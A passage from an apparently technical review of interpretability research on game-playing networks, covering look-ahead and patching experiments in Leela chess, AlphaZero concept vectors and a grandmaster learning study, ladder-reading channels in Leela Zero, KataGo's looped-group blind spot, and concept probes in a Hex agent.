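- The weaker network fails to find the solution.

Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. A new condition also required each corrupted board to make both first moves worse. Otherwise, a patch might favour one line simply because the corrupted board did.

With the two lines labelled A and B, patching the square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because the output head reads that square directly. But patching the square of B's 3rd move also often raised the odds of A's first move, even though neither line's first move lands on that square. The effect was clearest in the kinds of puzzle where L12H12 is most active. The head also seemed to move information from the 3rd move to the first within each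 line, with little passing between the lines.

That separation fits the design of Leela's output head, which scores each move from its start and end squares. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a different method, sparse replacements for Leela's layers, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, and also report parallel reasoning consistent with this design.

With two lines, the experimenter can name the alternative move beforehand, whereas the single-line tests could only make the right move less likely, and whatever Leela played instead was incidental. Corrupting line B's future squares shifts probability to the move that starts line A, which is sensible and has its own plan. If Leela gives the two moves nearly equal probability, a small shift is enough to change which one it plays. Cruz says that corrupting one line's squares often leads Leela to pick the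 other line, but the results are average changes in log odds, not a count of the puzzles in which the top move changed.

However, the output head's arithmetic can produce this rise without any change in how Leela rates A. Suppose Leela gives 40% to each of the two moves and 20% to everything else, and an edit lowers B's logit by 1 and changes nothing else. B's weight falls from 40 to 40/e, or about 14.7, and A's probability becomes

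40 / (40 + 14.7 + 20) ≈ 54%

A gained 14 percentage points because the competing line got worse. The corrupted board spoils both lines, so a patch that did general damage would have hurt A too. The result therefore shows that Leela represents the two lines separately enough for an experimenter to damage one and largely spare the other.

This is closer to a veto than to a choice of plan. Both lines were already candidates for Leela, with at least 30% each, and the experiment had no way to make it play a third. Each patch also still needs a corrupted copy of the specific position, and the method only works on positions where Leela has two such candidates, which are very rare.

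The puzzle groups are also small. The published patching plots cover groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, two of which fall below the minimum of 50 that Cruz set for the single-line analysis. Leela's split was also noticeably uneven in half to two thirds of the puzzles, which Cruz thinks may explain some of the weak effects.

### Calculation or long patterns?

Since Jenner and colleagues announced their results, readers have disputed whether Leela is really calculating. The answer matters for steering because if Leela works out the consequences of moves in general, it might do the same for a move that an experimenter wrote into its activations. If it instead recognises patterns, an edit would probably work only when it completes a pattern that Leela has learned.

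In the comments under the announcement, one reader argued that learned patterns could explain the results, using the knight sacrifice as the example. A network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Early on, it would sometimes suggest the sacrifice when it fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 to block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. The network would then need information about h4 to choose the knight move, and erasing that information would disrupt that choice, as the patching experiments found. But it would have learned one very detailed pattern, without ever simulating the rook's move to h4 and evaluating the result.

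The reader concluded that these methods can't distinguish between the two explanations even in principle, and proposed a thought experiment that could. The experiment would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, with one tactical motif removed from the examples of forced mates but kept in the examples of best moves. A network that recognises patterns would still play the combination but fail to predict the mate, whereas a network that looks ahead could detect the mate by following its own moves to the end.

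Jenner did not accept that there are two clearly different things. A network could learn the exception about the bishop for those exact squares, for any rook mate on the h-file, for any rook mate, or for bishop mates as well. Each step makes it a little more like a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle of that range and expected a network to pass the proposed test if the missing motif were narrow. The reader replied that breadth is irrelevant, because real calculation gives near certainty even in combinations the player has never seen.

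The reader's objection seems right about what patching can show. In the AXRP interview, Jenner argued that a very small intervention on the right square often cuts the top move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, while one of the same size elsewhere does almost nothing. That contrast is strong evidence that the square of the future move matters, but the detailed pattern would produce it too, since it also depends on h4 and not on most other squares. Jenner acknowledged that the experiments don't show which algorithm Leela uses. Leela might start from an attractive future move and prepare for it, or take each candidate move and evaluate what follows.

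Cruz's results give some support to both sides. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares at different points in a line, which is hard to explain if Leela stores each combination separately. But it is not obvious why a general procedure for trying out moves would rely on different heads depending on whether the line ends in mate or whether two moves share a square. The mechanism looks more like a collection of reusable parts, each suited to a family of tactics, which is close to the middle of Jenner's range. Cruz admits that the experiments can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

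The same critic later looked for signs of calculation in Leela's answers to composed chess problems, which are unlike positions from real games. After filtering, 1,895 problems with a single winning move remained, and Leela found the first move in slightly more than half. It solved long mates more often than short ones, although longer mates should be harder for a player who calculates. Its value output gave an average winning probability of around 40% for the mates it solved and 30% for those it missed, but these figures should have been close to 100% if it had calculated the mates.

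This is good evidence that Leela often finds such moves without seeing why they win. It is weaker evidence about the puzzles in the other studies. Jenner replied that many of the composed problems are probably too hard for Leela, which then picks the right first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural. The look-ahead studies filter their puzzles with a weak network to avoid this, and on those puzzles, patching the 3rd-move square also affects the value output. The critic accepts that the results are compatible with a mixture of calculation and pattern recognition in which pattern recognition contributes more.

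Sandmann and colleagues found another reason not to equate traces of look-ahead with calculation that decides the move. Among 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its final output, 45.6% lead to checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. Probes and patches detect the winning continuation in these puzzles too, yet Leela doesn't play it, as a person who had calculated a mate in two would.

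### Unfamiliar positions

A network that calculates should be able to handle positions unlike its training data, as long as the rules stay the same. Cruz came across a small test of this when looking for 112 puzzles in which both of Leela's top moves lead to mate in two. Lichess's 4 million puzzles contained none, so Cruz built some by hand. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela did not always choose a mating move. In one, it ranked other rook moves higher, and L12H12 attended only weakly to the mating squares. When Cruz changed the position to discourage those rook moves, Leela ranked the mating moves higher and the head attended to their squares much more strongly.

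Leela's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so if the rook moves also won, Leela had little reason to prefer the short mate, even if it had found it. In these positions the head also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other, which it did not do in the two-branch experiment, so the head may not always keep lines separate.

The most thorough test on unfamiliar positions used a different network. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the move that the engine Stockfish would choose. Before training, they removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise only through pawn promotion and made up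 less than half a percent of the data. They then tested the network on what it had never seen:

| Test | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Starting positions with shuffled back ranks | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

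The puzzles are the most relevant to look-ahead because they usually have one clearly best move. The network did almost as well on unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones, finding the complete solution in 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. Its few illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were all attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king. The rule against exposing the king is the closest to look-ahead, because a player has to notice what the opponent could capture next to follow it. The network broke this rule in only 4 of 342 positions with a pin.

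The agreement figures for the other two tests are harder to interpret. A starting position has many reasonable moves, so disagreement with Stockfish isn't necessarily a mistake. On the boards full of knights, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 13.8% of the time, which is what choosing at random would give with about 72 legal moves. But White is so far ahead in these positions that many moves outside the top ten probably win too.

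In whole games of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank but keeps the aim of the game, the network's Lichess rating was 1571, about the same as its 1550 in standard chess. But against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it fell from third place out of six in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960 either, whereas Stockfish searches as usual. If so, the network does play worse in Chess960 despite its steady Lichess rating, and some of its strength in standard chess comes from familiar positions.

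Changing the aim of the game hurt the network's play more. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network's rating fell to 1178 and it finished last in the tournament, though it still won 76 of 250 games as Black, with an objective it had never encountered. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found a steeper decline in general language models, which made illegal moves more often as positions became less like ordinary play. A network trained on chess positions seems to learn the rules more robustly than general language models do.

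Mészáros and colleagues did not intervene on their network, so their results can't show whether it represents future moves as Leela does. They also didn't remove a tactical motif from the training data. A fork or a pin works the same way with three queens on the board as with one, so the network could have solved the unfamiliar puzzles using patterns it already knew. Still, filtering the training data, as they did, is the right method for the thought experiment. A closer test would be to train a network without any knight sacrifices of the kind in the running example, then check whether it finds them anyway and whether patching h4 still stops it.

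## What are AlphaZero's concept vectors, and what have they been used for?

The look-ahead experiments on Leela deal with particular moves on particular squares. Players also reason with general concepts, such as king safety or control of the centre, which apply to many positions and can't be found at any single square. Researchers studying AlphaZero have therefore looked for concepts as directions across a whole layer, which is the kind of direction that steering requires.

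### Human concepts across training

McGrath and colleagues tested which human concepts a probe could read from AlphaZero, at what depth in the network, and after how much training. They took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive and labelled the positions with the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and with 116 other concepts that they programmed themselves, such as forks and pins. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others, for every block of the network and for many checkpoints saved over the course of a million training steps.

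With 16,384 activations per layer, a probe can easily fit noise. McGrath and colleagues therefore chose the weights w and constant b that minimise

average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here c is the concept's value and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. The controls were probes of the raw input, probes of an untrained network, and probes trained to predict random numbers.

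They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's total score, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers in every copy from 64,000 training steps onwards. Many concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps, and the network's play changed in the same period. At the start of training, the four standard replies to White's king-pawn opening together had 20% of the probability, as they would if the network chose at random among 20 moves. Their share rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

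Probe accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Probes for whether the opponent threatens mate in one, however, kept improving through the whole network. Detecting this threat requires information about the opponent's next move, so McGrath and colleagues saw the result as evidence of at least one move of look-ahead. Probes for Stockfish's measures of threats and material peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then got much worse. Later layers may discard this information after using it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

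McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the concepts. Material was the first concept to get a large weight, and the weights of king safety, threats and mobility grew from about 32,000 training steps. When they used only the difference in the number of each piece, the fitted weights came close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 steps. This links the concepts to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, but the analysis uses only Stockfish's labels and AlphaZero's output, not the activations in between.

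The authors warn that a probe may learn something that accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself, and that testing it on new positions won't reveal this if the two occur together there as well. In their own data, the probe for Stockfish's total score had partly learned something else. Among the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated 12 better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take them into account.

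A probe can also score low on a concept that the network represents. Suppose the network marks the square of any queen that can be captured. A probe with few weights will read only the squares where this happens most often and miss capturable queens elsewhere.

McGrath and colleagues considered overwriting the activations that a probe reads, to see what would change in later layers. They did not try it, and warned that the edit might push the network "far off-distribution", into states that never occur in normal play, and make the later computation incoherent. In the 2022 journal version, they added that their concepts seemed to cover only the earlier layers and that finding concepts in the later layers would require new methods.

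### Deriving a vector from lines of play

Several of the same researchers then developed such a method in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

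The method represents a concept as a vector v in one layer. The vector has as few non-zero entries as possible while satisfying a list of inequalities, which depend on the kind of concept. A static concept is visible in a single position. If people have already labelled positions that show it, each position can supply one inequality, such as v·z ≥ 0, where z is the layer's activation vector for that position. Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check that the method worked.

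The new concepts are dynamic, meaning they show up over a sequence of moves and give a player a reason to follow one plan instead of another. Nobody has labelled such plans, so the researchers used AlphaZero's search in place of labels. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the network, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something about these positions that the weaker one had not.

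In each position, they ran the search and took the line that it preferred, along with a line that it had explored and rated lower. They passed the positions along both lines through the network and recorded the activations, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the other. They then solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

where T is the length of the lines. At each step, the preferred line has to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected one. (In practice the inequalities need some margin, because a vector of zeros satisfies them all.) If the concept matters only to the player to move, the inequalities apply to every second position.

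A line can also be good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and in that case the inequality is reversed. The researchers left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them was probably arbitrary.

Very many vectors fit a single pair of lines, because the pair gives only one inequality per step, while v has 16,384 entries in the layers Schut and colleagues used. They therefore added rejected lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves. This narrows the choice, but the vector still comes from the search tree of one position and may not describe anything beyond that position.

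They chose the layers by comparing AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. They passed positions from both through the network and calculated the rank of the activations (the number of independent directions they span). At layer 19, the last before the output heads, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. At layer 23, in the policy head, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The raw positions from AlphaZero's games had a slightly lower rank than the human ones (728 against 730), so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the gap. A gap of 3% to 5% shows that AlphaZero's games produce some patterns of activation that the human sample doesn't, but not that those patterns amount to knowledge. The filters that follow address that question more directly.

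### Can another network learn the concept?

The first filter tests whether a concept is useful to a player who lacks it. For each vector, the researchers searched for prototypes, which are other positions where the same inequalities hold between AlphaZero's preferred line and a worse one. As the student, they chose an earlier copy of AlphaZero that could play chess but picked the same move as the final network in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

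For the concepts the paper plots, a student that made 50 passes through a small set of prototypes reached a level on the concept that ordinary self-play had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, which is good evidence that the choice of positions mattered, and not only the strong player's answers attached to them.

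However, the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random test positions. If each set of prototypes taught only its own concept, it should have given little advantage there. The prototypes may therefore be better teaching material in general, perhaps because they contain clear plans, and some of the gain may have little to do with the particular concept.

### Is the concept new to people?

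The second filter compares each vector with human play. The researchers extracted a set of basis directions from the activations for grandmaster games and another from those for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is

(error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

where each error is the squared distance between v and its best reconstruction. They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed a further 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both.

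The comparison may slightly favour novelty, because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games and directions drawn from similar games should fit them better. It also measures novelty against the games people have played rather than the ideas they would recognise. Schut and colleagues concede that the new concepts may be closely related to known ones and that any description in words will make them sound familiar.

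One of their examples shows the difficulty. White can develop a bishop to e3, a natural move and the one a grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, so that Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. Provoking a weakness this way is a standard idea, but here the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, which allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing.

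In a second position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The authors admit that it is unclear what the two positions have in common. They looked for clues by linking the new vectors to those for known concepts, and found connections with space and recapturing. This vagueness is a practical problem for steering with the vector, because it is hard to predict what kind of play more of the concept should produce.

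### The study with four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept in each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

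| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues report the last change as +6%, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%).

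All four players improved, and the researchers assigned puzzles to the stages at random, so the later puzzles were not systematically easier. But the numbers are very small. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the first player had solved none at the start, so that player's score could not have fallen. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

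The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. Even so, the average gain would be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, which is still significant, but by a smaller margin.

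A larger problem is the lack of a control group. The student networks had a comparison with random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same final test. The players might have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who constantly look for non-obvious ideas, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. Each player also saw different concepts, so the results can't show whether one concept is easier to learn than another.

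The study supports the claim that the best human players can learn, at least in part, AlphaZero's choices in the selected positions. The vectors were used to select those positions. The grandmasters saw puzzles and lines of play, and the student networks saw positions and move probabilities. Nobody changed AlphaZero's activations, so the study doesn't show whether AlphaZero's choice of move depends on the vectors.

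### The one direct intervention

In the 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues also ran a test that changes AlphaZero's activations, which they call concept amplification. They strengthened a concept vector in the activations at layers 18, 19 and 23, then measured how well the network solved puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions that experts have sorted by strategic theme. The test used concept vectors for these themes, which people had named long before, and not for any of the newly discovered concepts.

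Amplification improved the results, though the preprint shows the gains only in a chart. But a table in the appendix shows that performance at layer 23 falls when the strength is set high. This would be expected if a large edit pushes the network into unfamiliar states, as McGrath and colleagues feared.

Most of the patches and ablations in Leela made the right move less likely, whereas this edit to AlphaZero made good moves more likely. The edit also used a general direction, which didn't have to be copied from a matching position. The result suggests that AlphaZero causally uses the vectors for human concepts, or at least that its later computation responds to them in a sensible way.

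Amplifying a concept vector on themed puzzles still falls short of choosing how AlphaZero plays. In a puzzle about knight outposts, the right move already serves the theme, so amplification pushes the network towards something the position calls for. The puzzles don't test steering, which would mean getting AlphaZero to look for an outpost when it would otherwise have attacked the king, without causing it to blunder.

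The main text of the journal version omits the amplification test. There is therefore no published evidence that the most distinctive vectors, those used for the grandmasters' puzzles, influence AlphaZero's moves. A test would be fairly simple, because every vector has prototypes with known solutions. In the position with the bishop, for instance, one could subtract the vector and see whether AlphaZero switches from g5 to the natural e3, and whether subtracting a random vector of the same size has the same effect. Outsiders can't run the experiment, since AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. Researchers have since applied concept steering to open networks such as Maia-2.

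### Choosing a layer

A natural place to add a concept vector is the layer where a probe detects the concept best. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence about which layer that is. They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at about 2750 Elo without search. They trained probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, including knight outposts and control of the centre. One type of probe was a version of Schut and colleagues' sparse vectors, fitted to pairs of positions with and without the theme.

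The probes were most accurate in the early layers, at 70% to 85% for layers 2 to 5. By layer 15, accuracy had fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which are closer to the network's choice of move, drift towards "alien" representations.

They also collected 240 positions from Chess960 games, which begin with shuffled back ranks, and had experts label them with the same themes. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions. The paper reports a drop of 10% to 20%, but its own table shows drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, averaging about 8. For knight outposts, the sparse vector's score fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Vectors fitted on ordinary positions therefore carry over fairly well to unusual ones, but steering with them is likely to be less reliable there.

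The decline with depth is harder to interpret than the word "alien" suggests. Two of the three probes read only the vector from which the network computes its assessment of the chosen move. In the late layers, that vector may hold little besides the assessment, and the information about outposts may be elsewhere. The third probe reads every token and also gets worse with depth, but it was the weakest of the three throughout, so its failures are less informative. The dataset is also small, with 1,500 positions in the whole suite, compared with 100,000 for many of McGrath and colleagues' probes. In AlphaZero, most concepts levelled off in the later layers, so the decline isn't general to chess networks.

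High probe accuracy in the early layers is also hard to interpret. An outpost depends on where the knight and the pawns stand, and the input already contains their positions. Lomasov and colleagues don't report how accurate their probes are on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network, so it is unclear how much of the 85% accuracy depends on what the network has learned to compute. A direction that mostly describes piece placement would be a poor way to change the network's strategy, because adding it might only distort the information about the board that later layers receive.

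Choosing which layer to edit therefore involves a trade-off. An edit in an early layer uses a direction that clearly matches the human concept, but many later layers can correct or discard it, as happened to the robot's progress signal. An edit in a late layer is close to the output, but the network may have already finished using the concept. If AlphaZero uses threat information only in its early layers, adding a threat direction at layer 18 would come too late. Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in the late layers partly because those layers are more likely to influence the move. Their amplification test worked there for human themes, even though Lomasov and colleagues could barely detect similar themes in the late layers of their transformer.

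Probe accuracy can therefore only identify candidate layers. A sensible starting point is the last layer where the concept is still easy to read, and clearly easier than from the raw input. The experimenter then has to add the vector at several depths and strengths and measure which moves change. The best layer may differ between concepts, since mate threats became more readable all the way through AlphaZero, while the readability of material peaked early.

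## What is known about Go and Hex networks?

AlphaZero's training method has also produced strong networks for Go and for Hex, a simpler game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Researchers have edited these networks much less than chess networks. Go has a pattern called the ladder that looks ideal for testing look-ahead, because the play is forced for dozens of moves and the result can depend on one stone on the far side of the board.

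### Ladders

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

A ladder begins when the attacker leaves a group with a single liberty. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat in a diagonal zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge, runs out of liberties and dies. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the group connects to it and escapes.

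A ladder can last up to about 60 moves, according to xela's Go forum post *How LZ reads out ladders*. People learn to read ladders early because there is only one line to follow, but Go programs have long had trouble with them. KataGo's network doesn't have to work them out, because its inputs already mark the stones that a ladder would capture and the moves that would capture them (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019).

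Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, therefore studied Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that receives only the recent stone positions and the side to move. (Leela Zero is a different network from the chess-playing Leela.) Du examined the network without its search. The largest version has 40 layers, each with two convolutions and 256 channels. Each channel holds one number for every point, forming a 19×19 map of the board.

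### One channel in Leela Zero

Du made 50 pairs of boards, each showing the start of a ladder with and without a single breaker stone, and always with the attacker to move. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it (both from averages of log probabilities). So the network distinguishes ladders that work from ladders that don't, at least in simple cases.

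To find where, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run without one. The effect of a patch is

(patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is the average log probability of the ladder move. A patch that accounts for the whole difference between the boards scores 100%. The table converts Du's two largest effects back into probabilities.

| Activations replaced | Effect | Probability of the ladder move |
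|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0–4 | 15.7% | about 27% |
| Channel 118, layers 0–4 | 79.9% | about 6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Channel 118 therefore carries most of the information about the breaker, although it makes up only 1 in 256 of the numbers in those layers. Du doesn't report checking the choice of channel on a separate set of boards, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance, because channel 118 has a fivefold lead over the next channel.

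The computation around the channel is much more spread out. Du traced its inputs to 154 combinations of layer and channel, which together recovered only about 40% of the channel's effect. After layer 4, the information spreads through much of the network. The channel also covers only one of the four diagonal directions in which a ladder can run. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found similar early channels for the other three.

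### Does Leela Zero play out the ladder?

Du hoped to find signs of internal search, and a few channels seemed to play out the ladder in Du's plots. But these channels weren't causally relevant to the ladder move, so the plots alone would have suggested a search that the network doesn't appear to use.

The timing is also evidence against a search. With two convolutions in each layer, information can travel at most two points per layer. In one of Du's examples, the breaker can't affect the ladder move before four layers have passed, and channel 118 shows a clear difference by then. A ladder takes four moves to advance one point diagonally, so a network that played it out one move at a time would have to play eight moves per layer to match that speed.

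Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics. That seems right for these boards, but a heuristic is easy to find on them. When the only possible breaker is a single stone, the network can just check whether the diagonal is clear, without considering any future move. Breakers can be far more complicated, and a ladder with no such shortcut would be a better test of look-ahead. Du also had to restrict the dataset to two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders, which one would not expect from a general procedure.

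Channel 118 isn't specific to ladders. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same. It probably marks something like "a defending stone lies along this diagonal". Du's claim that the network has judged the ladder by layer 4 is too strong, because other parts of the network still have to combine this signal with the fact that there is a ladder.

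The result reaches causal use, one of the three levels of evidence. It is comparable to the patching results in chess, with the advantage that the location is fixed. Channel 118 is the relevant channel for every ladder in its direction, whereas the important square in a chess puzzle changes with the solution. An experimenter could try writing a breaker into the channel by hand. Du didn't do this, and every reported patch came from a matching board. Du also didn't report the opposite patch, which would erase a real breaker and might make the network start a ladder that fails.

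In another case, Du used knowledge of the network's internals to predict its output. The weights of the policy head showed that Leela Zero scores the option of passing mainly from activations along the top edge of the board, with a smaller contribution from the third row from the bottom. Du therefore expected passing to be more likely on a board whose best moves lie on that row. Du tested this with one artificial position in four orientations, which are equivalent under the rules of Go. Passing was two to three times as likely in the predicted orientation as in the others. Du changed the output by choosing the board, not by editing the network, but nobody would have made such a specific prediction from watching the network play.

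### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo has a weakness that would make a good target for an edit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though the program loses to human amateurs. The program gets KataGo to build a group that loops around and connects to itself, then surrounds and captures that group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

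To find out where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical boards. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop. The score changes by at most a point, and the best moves and which groups live or die stay the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

The researchers compared KataGo's activations on the two boards, again without search. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. The same channels stood out in two other pairs of boards, and also when the researchers kept the board fixed and compared KataGo with a later version trained on looped groups. As a control, they moved a stone on a board where the loop was already broken, and the channels did not stand out.

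This narrows the search to a few channels, but they may not be where the error begins. Wang and colleagues point out that the two versions of KataGo start to diverge around layer 21, so layer 26 may only show the consequences. The channels might also represent who is winning rather than whether a group forms a loop. Their sign depends on whose turn it is, and the difference was fainter in the pair where the looped group really was safe and KataGo's confidence was therefore justified. A channel that tracked the evaluation would behave the same way.

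This analysis included no interventions on the network. Its evidence is also weaker than a proper probe would provide, because it consists of visual comparisons on a handful of positions, with no test of whether the channels identify loops on new boards. The paper suggests layer 26 as a possible place for "targeted interventions", and its paired boards would make the first one easy. Researchers could copy the suspect channels' activations from the board with the broken loop into KataGo's run on the other board and check whether its evaluation recovers.

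A commenter on Du's post offers the more specific hypothesis that the network miscounts eyes, which in Go are empty points that a group surrounds. A group with two eyes is safe from capture. If the network counts eyes by passing partial counts from stone to stone, a count could travel around a loop and be added again each time, so that a doomed group appears to have plenty of eyes. The commenter recommends studying eyes before liberties because the network only needs to count to two and the consequence is nearly always the same.

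A successful edit would be useful because retraining hasn't solved the problem. KataGo's developers began adding looped positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, which was searching 65,536 positions per move.

### Reading a concept and acting on it in Hex

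In Hex, players take turns filling cells until one of them has an unbroken chain between their two sides. The simplest useful pattern is the bridge, two stones that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player can take the other and connect the stones.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board. They trained linear probes on about 2,000 boards per concept. As a control, they trained the same probes on boards whose cells had been rearranged in one fixed way, which keeps the information but removes the structure that matters in Hex. The score for each concept was the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on the control.

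They also tested whether the agent acts on each concept. For seven of the concepts, including the bridge, they built boards on which the agent wins if it plays the right replies and loses otherwise. The other two concern cells that aren't worth filling. A dead cell, for example, can't affect the result whichever player takes it, so the agent passed the test if it left such cells alone for the rest of the game.

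By the end of training, the agent could use all seven useful patterns to win, and the probes could detect them. But its play improved before the probes did, probably because the search can find a winning reply by trial even if the network doesn't represent the pattern. The network then learns the pattern by imitating the search. A behavioural test of the full agent therefore doesn't show what its network represents.

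The agent did worse with the cells it should avoid, and played pointless moves in 25% of those tests. The probes were also less accurate for these concepts. However, the agent's training, like Leela's, doesn't reward winning quickly. In one position that was already won, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. The agent may therefore fill a dead cell because the move doesn't affect the result, even if the network can recognise dead cells. A steering experiment in a won position would have the same problem, because the agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another and a small edit could change its choice.

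Lovering and colleagues show that probes can read the concepts from the agent's activations and that the agent can act on the concepts, but not that those activations cause it to do so. They say that they ran no counterfactual study. For example, they didn't check whether the agent fails to complete a bridge on the same boards where the probe misses it. All seven winning tests also require the agent to stop an opponent who is about to connect, so a general habit of blocking might be enough to pass several of them.

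### Go terms, and explanations from outside

The widest survey of human concepts in Go networks also reads activations without intervening on them. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers on 9,524 games. They trained linear probes on a network's activations to predict which Go terms appeared in the comment on a position. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a position whose comment used the term above one whose comment didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

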